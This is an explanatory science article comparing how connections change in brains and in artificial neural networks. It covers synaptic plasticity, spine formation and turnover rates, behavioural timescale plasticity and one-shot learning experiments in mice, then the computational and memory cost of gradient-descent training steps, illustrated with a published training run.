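# Learning in brains and in computers: what it costs to change a connection, and what that means for the speed of learning

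## What changes when a brain or a computer learns?

Learning, both in brains and in the artificial neural networks behind present-day AI, consists mostly of changes to the connections between simple units. Each network has a very large number of these units, which pass signals to one another, and the strength of the connections determines what the network does with an input. The connections are stored in living tissue in a brain and as numbers in memory in a computer. That difference affects how much time and other resources a change takes, and it may affect how fast the whole system learns.

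### Neurons, units and weights

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives input on branching fibres called dendrites. When the combined input passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down another fibre, the axon. One neuron passes a signal to another at a junction called a synapse. At most synapses, the spike releases molecules of neurotransmitter, which cross a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the receiving neuron, moving it a little closer to firing or a little further from it. In the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, most excitatory synapses (the ones that push a neuron towards firing) sit on dendritic spines, small protrusions on the dendrites. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing, uses estimates of 86 billion neurons and between 100 trillion and a quadrillion synapses for the human brain, with an average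 firing rate below one spike per second.

An artificial unit is a heavily simplified version of a neuron. It takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a stored number, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Each w is a weight, or parameter, and stands in for a synapse. A large positive weight makes one unit strongly raise another's activity, a negative weight makes it lower the other's activity, and a weight of zero has the same effect as no connection. Modern AI is still based on the comparison of a synapse with a multiplication, although Olin-Ammentorp calls it "undoubtedly reductive", since a real synapse releases its transmitter partly at random and its timing matters.

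The weights change during training. In the Microsoft Research podcast *Will machines ever be intelligent?*, Burger, Ahmad and Fusi describe how this works for a language model. The computer takes a passage of real text, hides the next word and has the model predict it. It then adjusts the weights by an amount that depends on the size of the error, and moves on to the next word. The usual method is gradient descent, which changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

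After training, developers normally freeze the model's weights. Running the model with these fixed weights is called inference. A frozen model can still use information in its current input, which is known as in-context learning. Nicolò Fusi, one of the speakers, gives the example of a password mentioned once and followed by hours of the *Odyssey*. A transformer, the design behind current language models, can still return the password at the end, although none of its weights has changed. Brains don't have separate phases for training and inference. Olin-Ammentorp points out that a person takes in new information and acts on it during the same activity.

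### Reading a connection and writing one

To borrow terms from computing, *reading* a connection means passing a signal through an existing synapse or fetching a stored weight for a calculation. *Writing* a connection means changing the strength of a synapse or the value of a weight, or making a new connection.

The central claim is that in brains writing is far slower than reading, while in computers the two take about the same time. This covers only storing a change. Something also has to determine which connections should change and by how much, and for a large artificial network that calculation takes much more work than putting the new numbers into memory, so training can be slow even when writing is fast.

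### Three kinds of change in a brain

The smallest change is synaptic plasticity, in which an existing synapse becomes stronger or weaker. A larger dendritic spine generally carries a stronger synapse, and the experiment in *Bidirectional in vivo structural dendritic spine plasticity revealed by two-photon glutamate uncaging* changed the size of spines in living mice. The experimenters covered part of the visual cortex with an inactive form of glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, and used a laser to activate it beside chosen spines. Repeated pulses enlarged 22% of the spines, and slow pulses (one or two per second) under different chemical conditions shrank 35%. Enlargement works on 95% of spines in slices of hippocampus, a region important for memory, so results from a dish may overstate how readily synapses change in an intact cortex.

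A brain can also form a new synapse between two neurons. This takes little growth where an axon already passes within about two micrometres of a dendrite, because a new spine can bridge the gap (Chklovskii, Mel and Svoboda, 2004, *Cortical rewiring and information storage*). Such a place is called a potential synapse, and the cortex has three to nine times as many potential synapses as actual ones. Most pairs of neurons within a few hundred micrometres of each other have at least one. In young rats, the axon of each pyramidal neuron (the main excitatory cell type of the cortex) nearly touches the dendrites of all its neighbours, yet forms synapses on only a few of them (Le Bé and Markram, 2006, *Spontaneous and evoked synaptic rewiring in the neonatal neocortex*). Whether a synapse forms also depends on the activity of both neurons, as *Opposing Effects of Neuronal Activity on Structural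 Plasticity* explains.

Some new synapses have the same effect as strengthening an existing one. Bennett, Kirby and Finnerty (2018), in *Rewiring the connectome*, picture a circuit as dots joined by lines. An extra synapse between two neurons that are already connected makes the line between them thicker, while a synapse between two previously unconnected neurons adds a line and may bring a neuron into a circuit it wasn't part of before. Most imaging studies show only one side of the synapse, so an experimenter who sees a new spine often can't tell which has happened.

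The largest change is the growth of longer wiring, when axons or dendrites extend new branches to cells that were out of range. This happens on a large scale during development, but in adults it happens mainly after damage. After the loss of a finger or limb, or an injury to the retina, axons in the adult cortex can grow across several millimetres. Bennett and colleagues find little evidence of comparable growth between regions of the healthy adult brain, though one tracing study reported new axonal connections in monkeys that had learned to use tools. When long-range axons do rewire in healthy adults, they mostly rearrange their final branches.

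Rewiring uses far more resources than adjusting existing synapses, so it should have some benefit. A calculation by Chklovskii and colleagues suggests that the benefit is greater storage capacity. Suppose a neuron has 10 input synapses, each with four possible strengths. Each synapse can then hold log₂4 = 2 bits, which makes 20 bits in all. If the strengths are fixed but the 10 inputs can come from any of 100 candidates, there are "100 choose 10", or about 1.7 × 10¹³, possible selections, which is equivalent to roughly 44 bits (the paper prints 46). The choice of partners can therefore hold more than twice as much information as the strengths can. The drawbacks, in the paper's words, are "more elaborate biological machinery and slower learning", because the brain may have to find useful partners by making connections and testing them.

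Imaging in rodents links this kind of building to learning. *Cortical Plasticity during Motor Learning and Recovery after Ischemic Stroke* reviews experiments in which animals learned to reach for food. Extra spines began to form in the motor cortex one hour after the first session and kept forming for up to four days, then extra elimination returned the total to its starting level. Animals with more new spines learned better, but this is a correlation, and Bennett and colleagues stress that experimenters still lack a good way to block rewiring without affecting other kinds of plasticity.

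Estimates of the ordinary rate of turnover vary widely. In the Microsoft conversation, Subutai Ahmad of the company Numenta recalls a study of adult mice in which 30% of synapses, mainly weak ones, disappeared every four days while new ones took their place. Other estimates are much lower. *Structural Plasticity Denoises Responses and Improves Learning Speed* cites estimates that 75 to 95% of spines in adult mice remain stable over a month, and *Axonal Dynamics of Excitatory and Inhibitory Neurons in Somatosensory Cortex* reports that excitatory axons turn over 6% of their boutons, the swellings on the axon's side of the synapse, each week. Differences between brain regions may explain part of the gap, but the lower figures are the safer guide to the adult cortex as a whole.

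### What it means to build a connection in a computer

In a standard artificial network, units form layers, and each unit in one layer has a weight for every unit in the layer before it. Connecting a layer of 1,000 units to another layer of 1,000 therefore takes 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 weights. All of them exist before training starts, usually as small random numbers. During training, a weight may go from almost zero to a large value. In practical terms a connection has then appeared, but nothing has grown, because the same memory cells now hold a different number. Burger and colleagues draw the same contrast with brains, and Ahmad describes adding and dropping connections as a fundamental way in which brains learn.

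*Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* (Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues, 2014) uses a small example to show why a zero can stand in for a missing connection. The model network started with all 49 possible synapses between two groups of seven neurons. After it had stored its memories, the researchers removed the synapses that had stayed silent, which left 28, and the network worked exactly as before.

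The human cortex could not keep a place ready for every possible connection, so it has to build connections selectively. *Cellular computation and cognition* puts the full table of possible connections at 10¹⁰ by 10¹⁰, or 10²⁰ entries, nearly all of them zero. Even on the higher estimate of a quadrillion synapses for the whole brain, there are 100,000 possible connections for each one that exists. An artificial network can store full tables because its layers are much smaller.

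Learning in a computer has limits too. Designers fix the number of layers and units in advance, and training cannot add weights that the design doesn't include. Some networks deliberately leave out most of the possible connections. Adding more weights means enlarging the model, which may require installing more memory chips.

### Characteristic times

The table gives rough times for the basic events. The times for the spike, the lasting synaptic change, the transistor and the memory access are rounded textbook values.

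| Event | Typical time | Reading or writing? |
|---|---|---|
| Spike | about 1 millisecond | Reading |
| Transmission across a synapse | under 0.5 to 2.5 milliseconds | Reading |
| Lasting change in a synapse's strength | minutes to appear, hours to settle | Writing |
| New dendritic spine | minutes to hours for the protrusion, hours to days for a working synapse | Writing |
| Transistor switch | picoseconds (trillionths of a second) | Both |
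| Memory access | about 1 to 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) | Both |

The range for synaptic transmission comes from two ways of measuring it. *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome* gives a time of less than 0.5 milliseconds for transmitter to activate the receptors at fast synapses in the brain. *Differential effects of group III metabotropic glutamate receptors on spontaneous inhibitory synaptic* reports delays of 0.6 to 2.5 milliseconds in five pairs of cells from human cortex. These delays are measured from the peak of the spike in one cell to the start of the response in the other, so they include the time the spike takes to travel along the axon.

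How long a new spine takes to form depends on whether we count the first protrusion or a working synapse. Kwon and Sabatini (2011), in *Glutamate induces de novo growth of functional spines in developing cortex*, triggered new spines with glutamate and watched them form in real time. In young tissue, a protrusion can appear within minutes of a strong stimulus. A working synapse takes longer. Some experiments find that new spines match mature ones after a few hours, while the electron microscopy that Bennett and colleagues cite shows synapses on new spines within days.

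Even on the quicker estimates, building a connection in a brain takes millions of times as long as reading one, since an hour is 3.6 million milliseconds. A computer's working memory has no comparable gap between reading and writing, though flash storage, which keeps data when the power is off, does write more slowly than it reads. According to Olin-Ammentorp's figures, the NVIDIA H100, a processor widely used for AI, can move up to 3.3 terabytes per second to and from its main memory. At that rate, it can read ten billion one-byte weights (10 gigabytes) in about 3 milliseconds and store ten billion new values in about the same time.

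### Why slow parts can still make a fast learner

A brain works in parallel, which is one reason the table doesn't imply that brains must learn millions of times more slowly than computers. Each neuron is slow, but with 100 trillion to a quadrillion synapses and an average firing rate of 0.7 spikes per second, signals cross synapses about 70 to 700 trillion times every second. Many synapses can also change at once, so a thousand that each need an hour may all change in the same hour.

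A learner may also be able to use a change before its slowest part is complete. Doug Burger, the host of the Microsoft conversation, retells an example from *On Intelligence*, a book by Numenta's founder Jeff Hawkins. Someone repairs a basement step that has always been a little off and nearly falls on the next trip down. By the fourth trip, the stairs feel normal. Nobody has measured which synapses changed in this anecdote, but new wiring is an unlikely explanation. Bennett and colleagues think brain activity changes too quickly within a single training session for rewiring to be the cause. If rewiring contributes to learning from a single experience, they expect it to do so later, during consolidation, when a new, fragile memory becomes a lasting one. Until then, faster processes could store the new step height.

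A computer may rewrite a weight in nanoseconds and still need weeks of training, because each update improves the model only slightly and training takes a huge number of them. The question "How fast does it learn?" therefore mixes up three measures: the time that passes, the energy used, and the number of examples needed (how much a learner gains from each example is usually called sample efficiency). A learner can do well on one measure and poorly on another. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that training a language model with 10 billion weights from scratch takes about as much energy as a human body uses in 25 years. The training run takes a small fraction of that time, but the model needs far more text than a person could read in a lifetime.

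## How does a brain store something new, and how long does each step take?

A brain stores a memory in stages. Within seconds of an experience, existing synapses start to strengthen or weaken. Over the next few hours, neurons make new proteins that help some of these changes last, and over hours to days some neurons gain new synapses. These slow later stages fit the idea that brains write far more slowly than they read, but any account of slow writing has to explain how animals can also learn from a single event that lasts a few seconds.

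### Seconds to minutes: an existing synapse gets stronger

The best-studied form of synaptic plasticity is long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in a synapse's strength after strong activity. In its classic form, LTP depends on two kinds of glutamate receptor. The AMPA receptor carries the ordinary signal. Glutamate opens it, and charged particles flow in and push the neuron towards firing. In the NMDA receptor, a magnesium ion blocks the channel unless the receiving neuron is already strongly active. If glutamate arrives while the channel is unblocked, calcium enters the spine.

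The amount of calcium determines whether the synapse strengthens or weakens. According to *Opposing Effects of Neuronal Activity on Structural Plasticity*, a high level starts a chain of reactions that puts more AMPA receptors into the synapse, so the next pulse of glutamate has a larger effect. A low level makes the synapse lose receptors, which weakens it (long-term depression, or LTD). These changes begin seconds or minutes after the activity starts. The spine usually grows as its synapse strengthens and shrinks as it weakens. Connections on large spines tend to last longer than those on small ones.

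Repeating the activity strengthens a synapse only up to a limit. In slices of visual cortex, 10 to 15 pairings of a spike with an incoming signal are enough to produce LTP, and further pairings don't increase it (reviewed in Piette, Touboul and Venance, *Engrams of Fast Learning*, 2020). Kramár and colleagues reported in 2012 that a second round of stimulation in slices of rat hippocampus increased LTP further only if it came about an hour or more after the first. If the same holds in a living animal, practice without a break may strengthen these synapses little further during that hour.

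LTP needs some limit, because a stronger synapse makes the neuron fire more, which strengthens the synapse again. One process that counters this is synaptic scaling, where an overactive neuron weakens all its synapses by the same proportion. The synapses that LTP strengthened stay stronger than the others, so the neuron can fire less without losing what it has stored. Scaling takes hours to days, much longer than LTP.

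### Hours: new proteins make the change last

Early LTP uses parts that the synapse already has, such as nearby receptors and enzymes that calcium switches on. It fades within a few hours unless late LTP, which needs new proteins, takes over. The standard evidence is that when drugs stop cells from making protein, LTP starts normally but the synapse drifts back towards its old strength.

The neuron starts making the proteins when signals from active synapses reach its nucleus, where it copies the relevant genes into messenger RNA. Other machinery in the cell uses the RNA to build the proteins, which then have to reach the right synapses among the thousands on the neuron's dendrites. These steps make late LTP slow, and they use a lot of energy. The activity that triggers them can be brief, though. Piette, Touboul and Venance cite an experiment in which between 10 seconds and 5 minutes of activity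 switched on a first wave of genes.

Neurons can save some of the travelling time by keeping messenger RNA in the dendrites and making proteins there. *The dendritic engram* (Kastellakis, Tasciotti and colleagues, 2023) describes one such protein, Arc. Strong activity at one spine leads the dendrite to make Arc locally. Arc can then spread along the dendrite and collect in nearby inactive spines, where it helps to remove AMPA receptors.

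Changing one synapse can affect its neighbours. In one experiment that Kastellakis and colleagues review, researchers strengthened more than five neighbouring synapses at once, and the inactive spines among them shrank. But early LTP at one synapse makes LTP easier to start at other active synapses within about 10 micrometres. In an ordinary computer, overwriting one weight doesn't change the number in the next memory cell.

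### Hours to days: a new synapse forms

The same stimulation that produces LTP also leads to new spines. Most of the experiments in *Opposing Effects* found them 5 to 30 minutes after the stimulus, often after a rise in filopodia, thin protrusions that seem to be precursors of spines. The sending axons also have more boutons after about 15 minutes, but a working synapse takes hours longer to form.

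An increase in spines could mean that neurons produce more of them or that more of them survive. Small new spines appear all the time and most soon vanish, so LTP could raise the total just by enlarging some of them so that they survive. One experiment found that LTP stabilises young spines. But in several others, extra filopodia appeared after stimulation, which suggests that activity also speeds up production. In either case, new wiring is closely linked to LTP, because the extra spines and boutons don't appear when experimenters block NMDA receptors, which prevents this form of LTP.

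A connection can take much longer to form if the axon is too far away for a spine to reach. A branch then has to grow towards its target, which requires building material and a route through dense tissue, as well as new proteins at its tip.

In a living animal, the rise in spines can track learning. In *Training-Dependent Associative Learning Induced Neocortical Structural Plasticity* (2014), Chau, Prakapenka and colleagues taught mice that a touch on the whiskers came just before a mild shock near the eye. Mice that had learned this blinked before the shock. Each mouse had 30 trials a day. One group trained until it showed an early sign of learning, which took 2.25 days on average. Another trained until it met a stricter standard, which took 2.67 days, and a third until it had met that standard in two sessions, which took 3.8 days.

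The researchers then stained the part of the cortex that receives signals from the whiskers and counted the spines. In the two groups that had just learned, spine density was 50% higher than in untrained mice (0.18 against 0.12). In the overtrained group it was back to normal, at 0.11. Mice that received the same touches and shocks at unrelated times showed no increase, so stimulation alone doesn't explain it. Spine density also rises and then falls in the motor cortex when rodents learn to reach for food. But staining can only be done on a dead brain, so Chau and colleagues compared different mice at each stage. They couldn't tell whether the useful new spines survived while older ones disappeared, or whether most of the new ones disappeared.

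Kastellakis and colleagues describe an imaging study of motor training in living mice. New spines tended to appear close to stable ones, and the spines in these clusters lasted longer than new spines elsewhere. In other experiments, researchers mark the neurons that were active during learning, often called engram cells because they are thought to carry the memory. One day after mice had learned to fear a place, marked cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, had stronger synapses and more spines than unmarked cells. A single fear-conditioning session can therefore leave a visible change in the wiring by the next day, but this doesn't show that the wiring held the memory during the first minutes.

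### What the slower change adds

New synapses take longer to build, but they add storage capacity, as Chklovskii and colleagues calculated for ten synapses and 100 candidates. The same reasoning applies to the cortex, which has three to nine potential synapses for every actual one.

Let p be the share of potential synapses that exist. For a large number of synapses, the choice of which places to fill can hold at most

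[−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] / p

bits for each actual synapse. With three potential synapses for every actual one, p is 1/3 and the result is about 2.8 bits. With nine, p is 1/9 and the result is about 4.5 bits. A synapse with fixed partners would need roughly 7 to 23 distinguishable strengths to hold as much.

These figures are upper limits, because two possible synapses between the same pair of neurons may do nearly the same job, and choosing one over the other then stores little useful information. Still, the calculation gives a reason for a brain to use both methods. It can record something quickly by changing the strengths of synapses and add capacity over days by changing which neurons are connected.

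### Does 30% of the wiring change every four days?

The figure of 30% in four days comes from Subutai Ahmad, in the conversation between Burger and colleagues. He attributes it to a study in *The Journal of Neuroscience* that followed individual synapses in one part of the mouse brain for a couple of months.

The meaning of such a percentage depends on the calculation. One common measure is the turnover ratio, which *Rho GTPase-dependent plasticity of dendritic spines in the adult brain* defines as

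(number gained + number lost) / (2 × total number)

If a stretch of dendrite has 100 spines, loses 30 and gains 30, the ratio is 30%. Without the 2 in the formula, losing 15 and gaining 15 would also give 30%. The phrase "30% turnover" is therefore ambiguous on its own, but Ahmad speaks of 30% lost and another 30% gained.

Both readings are well above what *Learning-Dependent Dendritic Spine Plasticity Is Reduced in the Aged Mouse Cortex* reports. Out of 658 spines in the sensory cortex of four young adult mice, 2.7% were new after two days and 2.9% had disappeared. Doubling the loss gives about 6% over four days, a fifth of Ahmad's figure.

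The difference is clearer over a month. If every synapse had a 30% chance of disappearing every four days, only about 7% would remain after a month (0.7 to the power of 7.5), far below the 75 to 95% that other estimates give. Ahmad's point that weak synapses account for most of the turnover could explain much of this gap. If the same weak 30% kept being replaced while the rest stayed, 70% of the original synapses would remain after a month. But the cortex would then have to lose far more than 3% of its spines in two days.

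The hippocampus may be different. *Chronic 2P-STED imaging reveals high turnover of dendritic spines in the hippocampus* followed 14 dendrites in three mice over four days, using a microscope with a finer resolution than usual. Many spines appeared and disappeared, though the turnover rate in this region is controversial, according to the paper. Ahmad's figure may therefore be reasonable for some parts of the brain, but his remark that a brain will be "totally different a few days from now" is an overstatement.

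His explanation for the turnover is more plausible than the number. He thinks neurons keep forming weak connections in response to coincidences, most of them meaningless, and lose the connections that prove useless. This fits the evidence that LTP stabilises young spines and that larger spines live longer. It remains a theory, since spines that appear and vanish in images could also be growing at random.

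### How one event can change a synapse

Animals often learn from a single experience, which is the strongest objection to the idea that brains store new things slowly. A rat that falls ill after eating a new food may avoid the taste from then on, and a person can remember a conversation that happened once. Classic experiments on LTP make this hard to explain, because many of them pair the activity of two neurons 75 to 150 times. They also require the two neurons to fire within milliseconds of each other, while the events an animal needs to connect may be seconds apart.

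Some synapses need far fewer repetitions under the right conditions. Ahmad gives the example of touching a hot stove, when a flood of dopamine helps synapses strengthen very quickly. Slice experiments support the general idea. According to Piette, Touboul and Venance, dopamine can reduce the number of pairings that LTP needs in the hippocampus from 100 to between 5 and 10.

A more striking answer comes from behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity (BTSP). Researchers discovered it in place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot, known as the cell's place field. The cells in question are in a region called CA1 and receive much of their input from a neighbouring region, CA3. Regele-Blasco and Palmer (2024), in *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain*, review how a silent CA1 neuron can gain a place field in a single trial:

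1. As the animal runs, different CA3 neurons fire at different points along the track. Their synapses onto the CA1 neuron are still too weak to make it fire.
2. A plateau potential begins in the CA1 neuron's outermost dendrites. This is a large rise in voltage, driven by calcium, that lasts much longer than a spike and spreads through the cell.
3. CA3 synapses that were active around that time become stronger.
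4. When the animal next approaches the same place, the stronger inputs raise the neuron's voltage in a slow ramp until it fires. The neuron now has a place field.

An input can change a synapse if it arrives within a ten-second window around the start of the plateau. Wu and Maass (2025) summarise the measurements in *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)*. A weak synapse becomes stronger if its input arrives between three seconds before the start of the plateau and two seconds after it. A strong synapse becomes weaker if its input arrives from six to three seconds before the start or from two to four seconds after it.

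A mouse running at 20 centimetres per second covers a metre during the five seconds in which weak synapses can strengthen, so one plateau can link inputs from that whole metre of track. Faster mice cover more track in the same time, and experiments find that they have wider place fields, which is good evidence that the window lasts for seconds.

BTSP also differs from ordinary LTP in that the CA1 neuron doesn't have to fire. Input from the entorhinal cortex, which borders the hippocampus, sets off the plateau and so determines when the neuron can learn. A synapse's current strength then helps determine whether it strengthens or weakens, which gives BTSP built-in protection against runaway strengthening.

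### Testing BTSP with light

For some time, researchers could see new place fields appear but couldn't tell what had changed in the circuit. The synapses from CA3 might have become stronger, or the CA1 neuron might have become easier to excite. Fan, Kim and colleagues (2023) distinguished between these in *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity*. They gave neurons in mice one protein that made the voltage visible under a microscope and another that let light activate the cell, then watched the neurons while the mice ran on a ball through a virtual corridor.

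After 30 runs without stimulation, the researchers shone light on a chosen CA1 neuron for 300 milliseconds when the mouse reached a certain point on each of 20 runs. The light produced plateau potentials, and most of the targeted neurons gained a place field close to that point. Just before the point, the average firing rate rose from 1.7 spikes per second to 5.5 during the stimulated runs and 8.6 afterwards. Firing peaked about 13 centimetres before the place where the light had come on, as expected from a window that reaches further into the past than into the future. A day later, six of the ten neurons the researchers re-examined still had their place field.

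Fan and colleagues found that input from the neighbouring regions CA2 and CA3 had become more effective. Short test pulses to cells there made the CA1 neurons fire at 3.9 spikes per second before the new place field formed and at 8.8 afterwards, while their background firing hardly changed. The CA1 neurons themselves hadn't become easier to excite, since their responses to different amounts of light were almost unchanged.

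In a further test, the researchers silenced CA2/3 cells on the opposite side of the brain during the stimulation. The CA1 neurons still produced plateaus but didn't develop the new firing pattern. Once the silencing stopped, ten stimulated runs were enough to produce the pattern. The voltage still changed slightly even with the cells silenced, probably because inputs from elsewhere remained active.

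These tests are strong evidence that BTSP changes synapses in living animals. Each neuron received 10 or 20 stimulations, however, so they don't show learning from one event. The evidence for single trials comes from the earlier work that Regele-Blasco and Palmer review. The tests with pulses also involved only 17 cells, and Fan and colleagues don't rule out changes at other synapses. The mice didn't behave any differently with a few extra place cells, so the experiment links BTSP to a cell's response to a place but doesn't show how much BTSP contributes to what an animal remembers.

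### Can such a crude change store a memory?

A fast change to a synapse might be too imprecise to be of much use. Wu and Maass investigated this with a model in which every synapse has only two possible strengths, 0 and 1. If an input is active during a neuron's ten-second window, its synapse switches with a probability of one half:

new strength = 1 − old strength

The model assumes that inputs arrive at random within the ten-second window, so it uses a coin toss to represent their timing. Inputs that arrive in one half of the window strengthen weak synapses, changing a 0 to a 1, and inputs that arrive in the other half weaken strong ones, changing a 1 to a 0.

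The model network receives each item once. For every item, a random 0.5% of the memory neurons have a plateau potential, a rate that Wu and Maass take from experiments. An active synapse therefore has a 1 in 400 chance of changing when a new item arrives (0.005 × 0.5), so most of what the network has stored stays unchanged. With many more plateaus, each item would end up activating far too many neurons.

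Wu and Maass tested the memory by removing part of each stored pattern. The network could still respond to the incomplete version as it did to the full one, even with only two strengths per synapse. The model also made the responses to similar items more distinct, as human memory seems to do. It shows that one-trial learning doesn't need finely graded synapses, at least in principle. In real BTSP, synapses of intermediate strength change too, and the amount of change varies from trial to trial. Nobody yet knows whether a single contact point in CA1 has just two states.

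### One brief contact with sticky tape

Much of the work on BTSP concerns place cells, but one-trial learning also happens elsewhere. In *Striatal endocannabinoids drive one-shot learning*, Piette, Hubert and colleagues (2026) studied it in the striatum, a region beneath the cortex that helps to control actions and habits. They put a loose piece of tape, sticky side up, in an arena. A mouse found the tape, got stuck and pulled it off. At least a day later, the mouse returned to the arena, where there was a new piece of tape in another place.

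On the first visit, 71% of the 56 mice touched the tape within 15 seconds, compared with 29% on the second. Many now made detours, and 63% had learned to avoid the tape, as judged by a combined score of their behaviour. Contact for less than five seconds was about as effective as longer contact, and a separate group still avoided the tape after a month. Mice that had met non-sticky tape showed no such change. The researchers left out the 24% of mice that shied away from the tape at their first approach, because they could not measure learning in them.

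The team then tested the synapses between the cortex and the striatum by stimulating cortical axons with light. A day after the first contact, the response had grown in about half of the mice, and nearly all of these had touched the tape for 20 seconds or less. After a longer contact, mice could learn to avoid the tape without this increase, presumably through other synapses or another form of plasticity.

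Learning from the brief experience seems to rely on endocannabinoids, molecules that neurons make and that act on the same receptors as cannabis. At these synapses, 5 to 15 pairings of activity can cause a form of LTP that depends on endocannabinoids, but 25 to 50 pairings cause no LTP. About 75 pairings cause the ordinary kind, which depends on NMDA receptors. Many neurons fired only a few spikes or none during a brief contact, so the endocannabinoid kind fits the brief experience better.

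Brain slices gave more direct evidence. Fifteen pairings strengthened the synapses in slices from mice that had never encountered the tape, but had no clear effect in slices from mice that had briefly encountered it either half an hour or a day earlier. The most likely explanation is that learning had already used up this form of LTP. A hundred pairings still produced the NMDA form, so the synapses hadn't reached their maximum strength.

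To test whether the mechanism was necessary, Piette and colleagues removed the cannabinoid receptor from the relevant cortical neurons. After a brief contact, 18% of the 11 altered mice later avoided the tape, compared with 63% of the 16 controls. A drug that blocked the receptor in the striatum just before the first visit had a similar effect. But the altered mice did about as well as the controls after a long contact, and also after a second encounter. The mechanism therefore matters when an animal has only one short experience, and the brain has other ways to learn the same thing if it gets more time.

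### How slow is writing, then?

Fast learning of this kind mainly changes synapses that already exist. In the virtual corridor, the new firing pattern developed within a single session, while a new synapse takes hours to work like an old one. The tests in the hippocampus and the striatum both found stronger transmission along existing pathways. Neither experiment tracked individual spines, so a few new ones may also have formed, but too late to explain the first effects.

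A single session of fear conditioning can still change the brain's wiring. It increases both the size and the number of spines between neurons that took part, according to the 2020 review by Piette and colleagues, and it can also make some hippocampal neurons easier to excite for several days. "One-trial learning" therefore describes only how much experience an animal needs, and the brain may keep changing for hours or days after the trial.

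The claim that brains write slowly applies mainly to building new connections and making changes last. If a signal takes about a millisecond to cross a synapse, BTSP's ten-second window is 10,000 times as long, while a new synapse takes millions of times as long. BTSP is still slow compared with a computer's memory, but it is fast enough for an animal that has to remember where it found food a minute ago. Four of the ten place cells that Fan and colleagues checked had lost their new field by the next day, so a synapse that changes within minutes doesn't always keep what it has stored.

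## Why is it cheap to change a connection in a computer?

A computer stores a weight as a pattern of electric charge in memory cells. The circuits that fetch the pattern can also replace it within nanoseconds, without the physical building that slows changes to a synapse. Most of the work of learning in a computer is calculating what the new value should be.

### One training step

Each training step has four parts: a forward pass, a measurement of the error, a backward pass and a weight update. A network with only two weights, one after the other, is enough to show all four:

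h = w₁x

y = w₂h

Let x = 2, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 3. In the forward pass, the computer calculates h = 1 and then y = 3. If the right answer is 5, and we measure the error as ½(y − 5)², the error is 2.

The backward pass finds the gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the error rises as that weight rises. It starts at the output, where the error changes with y at a rate of y − 5 = −2. Multiplying this output rate by h gives the gradient for w₂, which is −2. Multiplying the output rate by w₂ gives the rate at which the error changes with h, which is −6, and multiplying that by x gives the gradient for w₁, which is −12. Both gradients are negative, so raising either weight would reduce the error.

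The update multiplies each gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the corresponding weight. With a learning rate of 0.01, w₁ becomes 0.62 and w₂ becomes 3.02, which moves y to about 3.74 and cuts the error to 0.79. With a learning rate of 0.1, y overshoots to 10.88 and the error rises to more than 17. Each step has to be small because a gradient describes the slope only near the current weights.

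A language model goes through the same steps with billions of weights. Its input is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for every possible next token. The error is large if the model gave a low probability to the token that came next.

In the forward pass, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N weights needs about 2N operations. The backward pass needs about 4N, because the computer does two calculations of that size. One finds the gradients and the other carries the signal back to the previous layer, just as the computer multiplied −2 first by h and then by w₂. The total is 6N operations per token, and for D tokens of training text it is

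6 × N × D

*ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, uses this standard estimate to compare open models. For a model with 10 billion weights, the estimate is 20 billion operations per token for the forward pass and 40 billion for the backward pass. This leaves out some of the work, such as relating the tokens of a long text to one another.

### What it takes to write the new numbers

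An H100 can overwrite ten billion one-byte weights in 3 milliseconds, but only if the new values are ready. A training update moves more data because the usual methods also store extra values for each weight.

The most common method is Adam, usually in a variant called AdamW. For each weight w, it stores a running average of recent gradients (m) and a running average of their squares (v). When a new gradient g arrives, the computer makes three replacements:

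m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.95v + 0.05g²

w ← w − learning rate × m / √v

These formulas leave out a few small corrections. The values 0.9 and 0.95 come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on two large open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The average m smooths out differences between one group of examples and the next. Dividing by √v makes the steps similar in size, whether a weight's gradients are large or small.

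To update one weight, the processor therefore reads four numbers (w, g, m and v) and writes three. At four bytes per number, it moves 28 bytes, while reading the weight alone moves 4. Developers also tend to keep a two-byte copy of each weight for the forward and backward passes, because shorter numbers move faster. Updating this copy brings the total to 30 bytes, 15 times the two bytes moved when reading the copy.

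Updating ten billion weights moves 300 gigabytes. This takes an H100 about 90 milliseconds at 3.3 terabytes per second, compared with 6 milliseconds to read just the two-byte copies of the weights. The numbers needed for the update fill 180 gigabytes, but an H100's main memory holds only 80. Three H100s could share the work and finish in about 30 milliseconds.

A learning update thus takes roughly 7 to 15 times as long as a read, so the claim that computers read and write equally fast is slightly overstated. But the gap is much smaller than the brain's, which is about 10,000-fold even for BTSP.

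Some recent models, including DeepSeek-V4, use a method called Muon to update most of their weights. Muon stores one running average per weight instead of two, but it does more arithmetic because it calculates each update from a whole table of weights at once.

### The numbers from a real training run

Few developers publish enough to show how much computing these changes take over a whole training run. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documents behind 41 model releases and found that only two met their criterion for reporting the computing used in the final training run. For some other releases, developers gave processor time but too little detail about how they had counted it.

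Soofi S is a German and English model from a publicly funded German consortium, and its documentation is unusually full. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) reports the model's size, training text and processor time. The processors are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do the same operation on many numbers at once.

| Soofi S | |
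|---|---|
| Weights | 31.6 billion |
| Weights used for any one token | 3.2 billion |
| Training text | 26.68 trillion tokens |
| Tokens per update | 25.2 million (50.3 million in the last 2,000 updates) |
| Updates | about 1.06 million |
| Processor time | about 253,000 hours on NVIDIA B200 GPUs |
| Calendar time | 50 days, from 24 March to 13 May 2026 |
| Operations, estimated as 6 × N × D | about 5 × 10²³ |

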